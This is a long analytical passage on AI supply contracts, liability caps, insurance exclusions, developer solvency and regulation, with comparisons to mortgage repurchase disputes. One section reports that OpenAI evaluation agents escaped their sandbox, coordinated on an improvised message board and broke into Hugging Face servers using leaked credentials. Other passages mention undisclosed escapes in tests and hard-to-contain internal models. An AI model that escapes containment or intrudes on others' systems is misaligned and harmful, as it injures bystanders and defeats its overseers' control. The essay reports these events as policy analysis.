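An AI model has a very short life compared with a mortgage. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions three versions of a single model family, Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, in its discussion of Anthropic's third quarter of 2026. If a lawsuit as long as MBIA's ended today, it would have begun in January 2016, about a month after OpenAI was founded.

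Suppose the hospital group uses one version of a model from January to August 2027, and the model leaves an allergy out of a patient's summary. In 2029 a doctor relies on the summary and prescribes the wrong drug, and in 2031 the patient sues. The hospital group might still be within the six years, but the developer retired the model long ago and the engineers who tested it have moved to other work. The group can't rerun the agreed test to find out how often that version missed allergies.

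This problem is easier to fix for AI models than for loans, because a developer can store exact copies of a model's weights and test logs. Storage is cheap compared with running the model. The contract should require the developer to keep both for as long as anyone could bring a claim, and to let an independent expert run the old version in a dispute.

A liability cap tied to the previous year's fees creates another danger. The cap may be based on the year before the claim rather than the year before the breach. If the hospital group stopped using the developer in 2028 and claimed more than a year later, it would then have paid no fees in the relevant year and could recover nothing. The contract should state which twelve months count.

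### What developers could pay

Anthropic has plenty of money now. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. In the first half of the year, it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter, but growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, so the net loss is weak evidence of whether Anthropic could pay a claim.

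If 500 hospital groups each won the $2 million their caps allow, Anthropic would owe $1 billion, or less than 1% of its cash. Without caps, 500 losses of $40 million would total $20 billion, which it could also pay. So for most claims a customer could bring under today's contracts, the obstacle is the cap rather than the developer's solvency.

The position could change if demand fell. Anthropic has $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), and expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing not included in that total. The $895.4 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

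Suppose Anthropic had to pay the $895.4 billion in equal annual payments over ten years and had no other costs. It would owe about $90 billion a year. At the present rate, its revenue is about $68 billion a year, and its cash would cover the difference for six years. If revenue halved, the cash would last less than two and a half years. The actual payment schedule will differ, and Anthropic expects to grow, but a company with fixed bills this large could quickly get into financial trouble.

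A hospital group would then be one creditor among many. Suppose a bankrupt developer had $100 billion left, owed cloud companies $400 billion under contracts it could no longer honour, and owed its customers $20 billion for breaking a safety promise. If all these creditors ranked equally, the customers would get about 24 cents of each dollar they were owed, whereas they would be paid in full if there were no cloud contracts.

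A developer that spends more than it earns has less room for error, because it has to keep raising money. Investors may support it through a bad year, but a customer can't count on that.

An AI downturn wouldn't necessarily produce a rush of claims like the one in 2008. A model that gives a wrong dose injures the patient, which gives the hospital group a reason to claim whatever the state of the market. But some customers have signed multi-year deals that they cannot cancel. If AI prices fell sharply, those customers would want to get out, and a skipped test would give them an excuse. Developers would then complain, as mortgage sellers did, that the claims were pretexts.

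A safety failure could also cause the downturn. If one flaw injured patients at 500 hospitals, other customers would leave and investors would get scared, so the developer would lose its income just as the claims arrived.

Anthropic warns investors about some of these risks in a filing covered by Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It says the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what its agents do. An agent that works alone for days could delete a customer's data or move its money. Anthropic also notes that it is unsettled whether the law will treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else. Such warnings are standard in a document meant to protect the company from its own shareholders, but this one is a useful admission for customers because a cap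 that a court refuses to enforce would expose Anthropic to much larger claims than its prices allow for.

### Able to pay, but hard to sue

A hospital group with a good claim against a rich AI developer may still decide not to sue because it relies on the developer's model. So if few customers sue AI developers, that doesn't prove that developers keep their promises or that they couldn't afford to pay.

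Suppose the group's claim is worth $576,000 after allowing for the risk of losing, and a lawsuit would cost $200,000. The group could expect to gain $376,000 by suing. If it also thinks there is an even chance that the dispute will end the relationship, and leaving would cost $1 million, it should expect to lose $124,000 instead. That would be a reason not to sue even if the developer made no threats.

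With mortgages, sellers mostly depended on the buyer. Lenders paid because they needed Fannie Mae as a customer. Even so, the government seems to have been lenient when a seller was important enough. The law professor Julie Hill, whom McCoy and Wachter quote, criticised it for sometimes letting Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac absorb losses that they could have passed to large banks. Smaller banks had to pay, even when this caused them to fail. A government that relied on one developer's models for defence or tax collection might be similarly lenient.

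Money held by a third party helps if the developer may go bankrupt. A buyer that is afraid to sue needs an automatic payment instead, such as a credit on next month's bill if a test log is late. The buyer could also ask the developer to agree in writing to pause the deadline for suing while they negotiate, so that it doesn't have to choose between suing now and losing the claim.

### Insurers are leaving AI out

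Liability insurance could pay a claim when the company that owes the money can't. But insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In 2025, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from 2026. These exclusions remove cover for bodily injury, property damage and some other harms "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". Their definition of generative AI includes almost any system that can produce text, images or code, according to the law firm Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*.

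By August, insurers had put this exclusion on at least 2,369 policies or policy records, and no insurer operating under a state's ordinary licensing rules offered a product to replace the lost cover, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). Those policies are probably a small share of American business policies. But *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that similar exclusions are spreading to policies that cover professional mistakes, and most businesses have not checked theirs.

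Other policies don't mention AI at all, which can be just as troublesome. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard, where silence could lead to disputed claims. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports an interview in which John Doyle, the head of the large insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if insurers adopt broad exclusions. Brokers earn money by selling cover, but the worry seems justified. If a nurse misreads a slightly wrong AI summary and a patient is injured, lawyers could argue for years about whether the injury arose out of AI.

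Insurance exclusions for AI matter most for the vendor between the hospital group and the developer. Suppose the vendor has promised the hospital group at most one dosage error per 1,000 records, breaks the promise and owes $40 million. The vendor has $3 million in the bank and a $10 million insurance policy. The hospital group recovers $13 million if the policy pays, but only $3 million if the policy excludes AI.

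Honigman therefore advises buyers to check that the vendor's policy covers AI errors, rather than accept an insurance certificate as proof, and to make AI insurance a condition of the contract. The dates of cover also matter, because policies for professional mistakes usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force. A vendor that cancels its policy in 2028 may have no cover if a patient sues in 2031. The contract can require the vendor to keep its insurance for several years after the work ends.

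Some insurers now sell separate AI policies, but few companies have bought them. Much of the evidence for the gap in ordinary policies comes from people who sell AI policies. For example, the study that Honigman relies on came out in association with Testudo, an AI insurer. However, the standard exclusions are public, and their wording matches Testudo's description.

There may never be enough insurance to cover the largest disasters. Anthropic warned in its S-1 filing that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

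### An insurer as the enforcer

Insurance can pay for harm without preventing it. A developer whose insurer pays every claim has less reason to test its models, unless it bears part of each loss or pays a lower premium for testing well. To set such a premium, the insurer has to know which developers test well, and it would have the same difficulty finding out as any other outsider.

An insurer could also enforce the contract in place of the buyers. If one company insured 500 hospitals against AI errors and paid their claims, it could try to recover the money from the developer. With 500 hospitals' claims to recover, a costly investigation would be worthwhile, and unlike the hospitals, the insurer wouldn't depend on the developer's model to operate.

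MBIA had this role in the mortgage market. Its contract gave it its own right to sue, so it didn't need the votes of 25% of the investors, and it pursued the seller for 11 years when an ordinary investor might have given up. But it had agreed to insure a pool in which about half the loans were defective, so it evidently hadn't inspected them carefully beforehand. An AI insurer would have to be more careful and see the developer's test results before it sold the first policy.

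### Money set aside in advance

Buyers can ask for three kinds of security for a developer's promises.

| | Who provides the money | If the developer goes bankrupt | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reserve | The developer, in its own accounts | Other creditors share it | The developer usually decides how large it is |
| Escrow | The developer, through a deposit with a bank | The buyer can still be paid, if the lawyers drafted it well | The developer can't use the money |
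| Insurance | An insurer | The policy can still pay | Exclusions and limits |

A reserve is the weakest of these protections for a customer. It makes the developer's accounts more accurate and may make its managers more careful. But the money isn't held separately from the developer's other assets, so in a bankruptcy the cloud companies would have as good a claim to it as the hospitals.

Escrow protects the customer much better. Anthropic could afford the $1 billion needed to cover 500 hospital groups, but it couldn't do this for all its business customers. They pay about $54 billion a year at the latest rate, if they still provide about 80% of revenue as they did in the first half of 2026. Depositing a full year's fees for all of them would take two-fifths of Anthropic's cash.

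Smaller deposits would be enough for promises about conduct. Suppose the developer owes the hospital group $50,000 each time it releases a version without depositing the test log, and it releases four versions a year. An escrow account with $200,000 would cover a year of breaches. The bank could pay within days of a missing log, and the group wouldn't have to sue or wait for a patient to be harmed. As with a mortgage penalty, the parties would have to defend the $50,000 as a reasonable estimate of the group's loss, such as what the group would spend to run the tests itself.

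Buyers could also copy dynamic provisioning by contract. A developer could pay 1% of each business customer's fees into a shared fund, which would grow fastest in a boom. At Anthropic's latest revenue rate, the fund would receive about $540 million a year. That would pay many ordinary claims, but if a single flaw caused $20 billion of losses, the fund could cover only a small fraction of them.

The hard part would be getting every developer to pay into a fund. McCoy and Wachter warn that if only some lenders have to build reserves, business will move to those that don't. A developer that paid nothing could charge 1% less, and a customer that had never suffered a serious failure might well take the discount.

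## Whose losses the contract covers and what buyers want

Even if a hospital group has a clear promise from a developer that can pay, and good evidence that the developer broke it, the group will enforce the promise only if it gains by doing so. Buyers ask for protection against their own losses, but many of the worst harms AI could cause would fall on other people.

Mortgage contracts had the same limit. A successful put-back paid the investor but did nothing for a borrower who had lost a house, or for neighbours whose houses lost value after the foreclosure. Still, investors bore much of the loss from bad loans, so a promise that protected them covered a good part of the harm. With AI, how much of the harm falls on the buyer depends heavily on what goes wrong.

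### Who bears the harm

| Who suffers | Examples | Hospital group's own loss if the harm costs $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The buyer | Wrong answers that staff have to correct, outages, leaks of its data | $1 million |
| People the buyer deals with | Injured patients, job applicants whom a tool rejects because of their age | Whatever the law makes it pay |
| Strangers | Attacks on other organisations, help for a terrorist building a weapon, an AI system that escapes its developer's control | Usually nothing |

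Suppose it would cost the hospital group $500,000 to obtain and enforce a promise that prevented one of these harms. The group should pay that to prevent an outage. Whether it should pay to prevent an injury to a patient depends on how likely the patient is to win compensation in court. If patients win only three times in ten, the group expects to lose $300,000 from an injury, so the promise isn't worth $500,000 to the group, though it would be to the patients.

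The gap is far larger for a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost 100,000 organisations, including the hospital group, $1 million each, or $100 billion in total. A safeguard that prevented it would be worth $1 billion a year to all of them together, but only $10,000 a year to the hospital group. If the safeguard cost $100 million a year, no buyer would pay for it alone, and each would prefer the others to pay.

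Developers' existing promises fit this division quite well. OpenAI promises data security, and a customer suffers directly when its data leaks. OpenAI and Anthropic both cover copyright claims, because a publisher can sue the customer. Neither developer promises anything about harm to strangers in its standard contract. Buyers' interests can't be the whole explanation, though, because security auditors also have better standards to work from.

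### How a lawsuit gives buyers an interest

An employer loses little when its software wrongly rejects good older applicants, because it hires someone else. Without a law against age discrimination, the employer would have hardly any reason to pay to test the software for age bias. The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* could give both employers and their software suppliers such a reason.

Workday sells software that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley says employers using its AI tools rejected him for more than 100 positions, and he sued Workday instead of the employers. The court found it plausible that Workday was its customers' "agent", because they had given it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). It did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing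 showed that it recruited candidates. If the agent theory succeeds, a supplier can be liable to people it has no contract with. Employers remain liable for how they choose staff, whoever built the tool, and Connecticut has expressly barred them from blaming the AI.

In May 2025 the court let the age claims go forward as a collective action, in which many people pursue one case together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a low standard at that stage. Before any finding that the tools discriminate, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) responded by urging companies that develop or deploy hiring AI to review their practices and reduce their liability.

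Workday has tried to narrow the case since then. In January 2026 it argued that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, where a selection method disproportionately excludes a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts elsewhere agree with Workday on this. In March the judge ruled on a motion to dismiss parts of the case. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing, who read the order, summed up its effect as "not much, carry on" (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). In June the judge let claims under California law proceed (People of Color in Tech, *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed*, 2026).

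More than 15,000 applicants now belong to the collective. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break it up, which would leave the applicants to sue individually, and the hearing is on 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

The answer strongly affects what a supplier would demand from the developer of its model. If each claim were worth $10,000, the collective could cost the supplier $150 million. If its members had to sue individually, few would hire a lawyer to recover $10,000, and if only 2% sued, the cost would fall to $3 million. A $5 million bias test that halved the discrimination would save the supplier $75 million against the collective but $1.5 million against individual suits, so the supplier would insist on the test only if it expected to face the collective.

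An interest that comes from liability extends only as far as the liability does. The supplier would care about rejections based on age, but not about equally arbitrary ones that the law allows, such as rejections of people with an unusual CV layout. It might also ask the developer for an indemnity instead of the test. Even so, this group is the most promising of the three for anyone who wants contracts to do more, because a legislature or court can increase the buyer's interest by expanding its liability, without changing the contract.

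### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for the answers elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet through a flaw in the system that supplied them with software packages, and left messages for one another on an improvised board. They found 14 exposed credentials for Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and combined them with previously unknown flaws to run commands on dozens of its servers.

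The agents that broke into Hugging Face took credentials and opened internal datasets, and the company had to rebuild servers, replace secrets and hire forensic specialists, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face later found that the agents had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). But it would have suffered the same attack even if it had never bought anything from OpenAI, so the question is whether OpenAI broke a promise to any of its own customers.

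The table checks the promises in OpenAI's May 2025 customer agreement.

| Promise to customers | What happened in July | Breach? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The services match their documentation | OpenAI reports no effect on how its products worked | No |
| OpenAI follows its security measures | Agents took control of a research cluster, but OpenAI reports no effect on customer data | Only if the measures cover research systems |
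| OpenAI keeps customers' information confidential | No sign that customers' information leaked | No |
| OpenAI covers intellectual property claims against customers | No sign of such a claim | No |

Only the security promise might apply. It refers to the security features "of the Services", which suggests that OpenAI had customers' systems in mind and not its research computers. A customer that proved a material breach could end the contract if OpenAI failed to fix it within 30 days, but it could not recover much money, because it had lost nothing. A developer's expected cost of a breach is based on the buyer's loss, so if the buyer loses nothing, that cost is zero even with no liability cap, certain detection and immediate payment.

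The hospital group's three hypothetical promises would not have helped either. The testing and re-testing promises cover only models the group uses. The incident promise covers serious harm at "any customer", but Hugging Face was attacked as a bystander rather than as a customer.

A broader clause could have given customers earlier warning. Suppose OpenAI had promised to tell them within 72 hours of any employee learning that one of its AI systems, released or not, had gained internet access without permission. An internal team saw this happen in late May, so the notice would have been due by early June, more than a month before the agents reached Hugging Face. A clause that covered only break-ins at other organisations would have achieved much less, because OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced it the next day, within the 72 hours.

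But hospitals have little reason to use their bargaining power to get the broader clause. They would also struggle to set a fixed payment for breaching it, since such a payment has to be a reasonable estimate of the buyer's loss.

Instead, a public official, California's attorney general Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling its safety promises deceptive and its conduct a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According to Xinhua, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped its control in tests more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. If that is right, customers who relied on OpenAI's public statements would not have known about roughly two-thirds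 of the incidents.

### Models that nobody buys

The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype. In updates to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had never intended to release the model and had since deactivated and encrypted it. No customer had a contract for this model, so none could have demanded that OpenAI test it before use.

Such models may become a larger part of the risk. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the report, both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

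Contracts could even be counterproductive, because a strict warranty raises the cost of selling a model but not the cost of using it in-house. If a developer can earn enough by having a powerful model do research, it might respond to demanding customers by selling them a weaker model and keeping the strong one. That would make the customers safer but might not protect people outside the contract.

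The developer bears some of the losses itself. OpenAI's agents caused an outage in its own systems on 4 July, and after the break-in the company delayed training runs and rebuilt its safeguards. Those costs give it a reason to contain its models regardless of what buyers demand. But they don't include Hugging Face's losses, and OpenAI restarted its evaluations after the outage without understanding what the agents had been doing.

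A customer could ask for promises about the developer's whole business. Banks do this when they lend, by restricting what a borrower may do with its other assets, because anything that ruins the borrower threatens the loan. AI customers have a similar but weaker interest. Agents that can seize a research cluster might one day reach the systems that hold customers' data, so a large bank that buys AI could reasonably ask how the developer contains models that it doesn't sell. The bank would be asking to protect itself, and would probably be satisfied if the research systems were well isolated from the bank's data.

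### When the buyer wants fewer safeguards

Some buyers would pay to have safeguards removed. After the attack, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intruders' commands with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face stressed that this was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, and OpenAI later admitted the company to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its cyber capabilities.

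The largest dispute of this kind is between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the mostly undisputed facts. Defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, later in a version called Claude Gov, under a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop the remaining restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

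Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree. If it refused, the Department would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on the day of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

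Anthropic based its case on what its models could do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Department switch to another supplier.

The Department argued that a vendor should not decide how it uses AI. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company can decline the government's business but cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This argument has some force, because voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but have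 no such power over a software supplier. But the people the two restrictions protected, such as Americans under surveillance, had no part in the negotiation, and the buyer was asking to remove their protection.

The courts have disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, but it accepted that the Department may choose its own AI vendor. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Department's exclusion of Claude under a separate procurement law. The majority found that the Department "had ample support" for seeing a national security risk in the continued use of Claude (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear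 the case, which was still going on in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic could afford to lose the contract itself, which was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about 0.15% of the company's latest annualized revenue. The ban on contractors was much more dangerous because it threatened sales to companies that had no objection to the restrictions. When the Washington court refused to suspend the designation in April, it described Anthropic's side of the balance as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (MeriTalk). Other developers that keep a restriction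 can also lose far more than one customer.

The dispute also shows that a usage restriction may achieve little. The limits on the Department were purely contractual, so Anthropic could not enforce them technically, and it had no direct view of how the Department used Claude. A developer can therefore have the same trouble as a buyer in proving that the other side broke its promises.

### Safeguards that protect everyone

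Defenders of contractual enforcement can reasonably reply that a demand a buyer makes for selfish reasons can also protect people the buyer never considered, because a developer often builds a safeguard once and uses it for all its customers. For example, a bank that gives an AI agent access to accounts will worry that criminals could hide instructions in an email to trick the agent into sending them money. If the developer trains its model to ignore such instructions, criminals will also find it harder to use another customer's agent to harm a stranger.

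A contract can protect strangers even if the buyer doesn't care about them, but the buyer's own benefit has to cover the cost. Suppose a monitoring system costs a developer $30 million and would prevent $500 million of harm to strangers. The developer will build the system if it also prevents $50 million of customer losses that the developer must compensate, but not if it prevents only $20 million of them, even though the total benefit would then be $520 million.

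The break-in offers some support for the reply. According to a heading in OpenAI's technical report (2026), the guardrails it uses in production "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". OpenAI had therefore already built safeguards for its products that could have protected a stranger. It did not use the same level of protection during the evaluation because it wanted to measure what the models could do without it. Strangers therefore benefit from the safeguards customers demand only when the developer leaves those safeguards on.

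How far a safeguard spreads depends on how easily the developer can vary it between customers. Anthropic's commercial models have three layers of protection: training, filters that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. Safeguards added through training probably spread best, since a separate model for each customer would be expensive. Filters and usage policies are much easier to change for one buyer. Claude Gov, for instance, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

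The reply is also weakest for the most serious harms. A hospital's demand for fewer dosage errors will do little to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. Filters that block such help are more likely to annoy legitimate customers than to attract them. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this.

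### Giving outsiders the right to enforce

In other industries, buyers have sometimes signed binding promises to protect people who were neither buyer nor seller. The best-known example is the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. In April 2013, the collapse of Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories, killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, clothing brands and two international union federations signed the Accord, and more than 200 brands eventually joined.

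Under the Accord, independent engineers inspected the brands' supplier factories and published what they found. A brand had to stop buying from a factory that refused to make repairs, but it also had to make sure the factory could afford them. If a brand broke these promises, the unions could take it to arbitration. They brought two cases in 2016 and settled both, one for $2.3 million. Factories went on to repair most of the hazards found in the first inspections, though public outrage and pressure from governments also contributed to this.

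The brands had not borne the workers' losses, but after the collapse their names appeared in newspapers around the world, which gave them an interest in factory safety. That interest was likely to fade, so the Accord gave the right to enforce it to the workers' representatives, who would still care about safety after the press coverage ended. An ordinary AI contract leaves enforcement to the customer, who may have had no interest in safety to begin with.

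A similar agreement for AI would be harder to arrange. Clothing brands had much more power over small factories than most companies have over Anthropic or OpenAI. An agreement among competing customers to stop buying would also need antitrust advice. Garment workers had unions to sign for them, but people don't know in advance whether they will be victims of an AI-assisted attack, so a public body would probably have to hold the right to enforce the agreement on their behalf.

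California has already obtained something like this from OpenAI. Bonta was one of the officials who cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, and he signed a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Politico reporting summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). California's bargaining power came from its authority over the restructuring, not from its purchases. The agreement did not prevent the break-in, and the claims that Xinhua describes in Bonta's lawsuit rest on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

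## Laws that write, back or replace the contract terms

California could sue OpenAI without being its customer because state law gives the attorney general that power. Other laws work through the buyer's contract, by requiring a particular term or by making a breach more expensive. American mortgage lending had laws of both kinds, and they fixed some problems that private promises could not fix.

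### Triple damages for false certificates

A lender that knowingly made a false claim on a government-insured loan owed triple damages plus a penalty under the False Claims Act, so a $70,000 loss could cost it $215,000. The penalty has since risen to between $14,308 and $28,619 for each false claim. According to the law firm O'Melveny, a company is liable even if it didn't directly know the claim was false, as long as it acted with reckless disregard or deliberate ignorance. A seller therefore can't protect itself by not checking whether its claims are true, as it might under a warranty limited to "the best of its knowledge".

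Insiders have a reason to report false claims too. An employee who knows of one can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

Suppose a developer sells a model to a federal veterans' hospital for $2 million a year and certifies on each monthly invoice that it has run the agreed safety tests, but runs none of them all year. If a court accepts that the model was worthless to the hospital without the tests, the developer owes $6 million, three times the price, plus a penalty for each of the 12 invoices, for a total of about $6.2 million to $6.3 million. An engineer who reported the false certifications could receive at least $900,000. A private hospital with the same contract would have no informant with a claim to such a reward and could normally recover at most $2 million.

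The sums in mortgage cases were much larger. Judge Furman's opinion in *United States v. Wells Fargo Bank N.A.* describes a government claim likely to total hundreds of millions of dollars, and in 2016 the bank agreed to pay $1.2 billion.

### When a broken promise is fraud

The Justice Department sued over loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac under FIRREA, a 1989 law that imposes civil penalties for mail and wire fraud affecting a federally insured bank. It won judgments of $1.27 billion against Bank of America, over loans from Countrywide, a lender the bank had bought, and $1 million against a former executive. A federal appeals court reversed both judgments in May 2016, according to the law firm Dorsey (2016).

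The court accepted that Countrywide might have broken its promises on purpose. But if the false statement is a promise in a contract, the government must prove that the seller already intended to break it when it signed. A deliberate breach later is not enough, according to Securities Law Alert's *Second Circuit* (2016). The lawyer Thomas Potter writes in *I Meant it at the Time* that the court found this especially true where the parties had agreed on their own remedy for a breach, which here was repurchase.

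The law professor Geoffrey Miller welcomed the ruling. In *Breach of Contract ≠ Fraud*, Miller argues that treating breaches as fraud would punish innocent parties and weaken incentives for efficient behaviour. Economists often defend a deliberate breach that saves the seller $100 and costs the buyer $60, because the seller can pay the buyer $60 and still gain $40. That defence depends on the seller paying the buyer's whole loss, so it fails when an AI developer causes a $40 million loss and pays only $2 million because of a liability cap.

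A buyer can avoid much of this problem by requiring the developer to sign a certificate with every release stating that it ran the promised tests. The court distinguished this case from earlier ones in which a company had made new false statements while performing a contract, such as false certificates of compliance. Suppose a developer honestly promises in January 2027 to test every version, then deliberately skips the tests in March 2029. Under the ruling, that is only a breach of contract. If the developer also signs a certificate in 2029 saying that it ran the tests, it has told a new lie, and the hospital group has a much better argument for fraud and perhaps for damages above the cap.

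### A rule for every lender

Sarah Bloom Raskin, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, complained in a speech that private mortgage contracts were so inconsistent that a badly made loan could breach one deal's warranties but not those of a very similar deal. She called for fuller disclosure about the loans. Panchuk reports the speech in *Reps and warrants prompt call to rehaul securitization contracts*.

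After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required bond issuers to disclose the repurchase requests they received, so investors could see which lenders' loans drew repeated requests. AI buyers have no equivalent disclosures to consult. A hospital group cannot look up how many other customers have accused a developer of breaking its promises, and private arbitration can keep such disputes from becoming public.

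Congress also went beyond disclosure. Under a federal rule issued in 2013, lenders must document and verify a borrower's income and assets, which rules out the "liar loans" that caused so many disputes. Federal examiners can check compliance, and both public authorities and private parties can enforce the rule, so enforcement doesn't depend on investors wanting to return loans. Hardly any investors wanted to while prices were rising.

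McCoy and Wachter think private promises need to be backed by a minimum standard like this across the whole market. Even better contracts and disclosures depend on lenders complying and buyers checking, and one group of careless lenders and buyers can undo the work of the others.

Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 applications and earn $3,000 on every loan. One lender spends $300 checking each applicant and rejects 100 of them. The other approves everyone without checking. It saves $300,000 on checks and earns $300,000 more from the extra loans, and it can use this $600,000 advantage to undercut the careful lender. The 100 extra buyers also push up house prices, which makes the careless lender's loans look safe. When prices fall, houses bought with the careful lender's loans lose value too. A rule requiring both lenders to check applicants removes the careless lender's advantage.

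### When the penalty is too harsh

Yet McCoy and Wachter call triple damages "overkill" unless the lender committed knowing fraud. Until 2015, lenders had to sign their certificates whether or not they could have detected a violation. A lender that earns $3,000 on a loan can afford to make it if the chance of owing $70,000 is below about 4.3%. If the lender would owe $215,000, that chance has to be below about 1.4%. The lender will turn away some people who would have repaid, including many with low or moderate incomes, whom government insurance was meant to help.

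*Bringing Lenders Back* (2021), an article on these loans, quotes the Justice Department's reply that insignificant violations do not create liability. This only partly reassures a lender, which would still have to argue in court about which violations were significant. McCoy and Wachter would instead match the penalty to the seriousness of the defect and the lender's degree of fault, and would excuse a seller that could not have found the problem through a reasonable investigation.

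For AI, this suggests reserving the harshest penalties for statements that a developer can easily check. A developer knows whether it ran a test, so triple damages for a false test certificate would deter little honest business, whereas triple damages for every undiscovered flaw might lead it to stop selling to hospitals.

### Written agreements under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems largely by what people use them for. Its "high-risk" category includes software that screens job applicants, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices that need an outside assessment. The hospital group's record summariser would count as high-risk only if medical-device law covered it, so a vendor of hiring software is a clearer example.

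Such a vendor has to meet duties on accuracy, record-keeping and risk management, and often needs the model developer's help to do so. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page requires the two companies to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other assistance the vendor needs. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) reads this as a duty that the companies cannot waive. The vendor could therefore ask how the developer tested the model and how well the model performed, as long as the vendor needs the answer to meet a specific duty. This considerably improves the buyer's bargaining position, since today's standard terms include no such commitment.

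A related rule applies when a company turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, for example by using a chatbot to rank job applicants. The original supplier must provide technical documentation, targeted access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". But the supplier does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, which it can do with one sentence in its terms of use.

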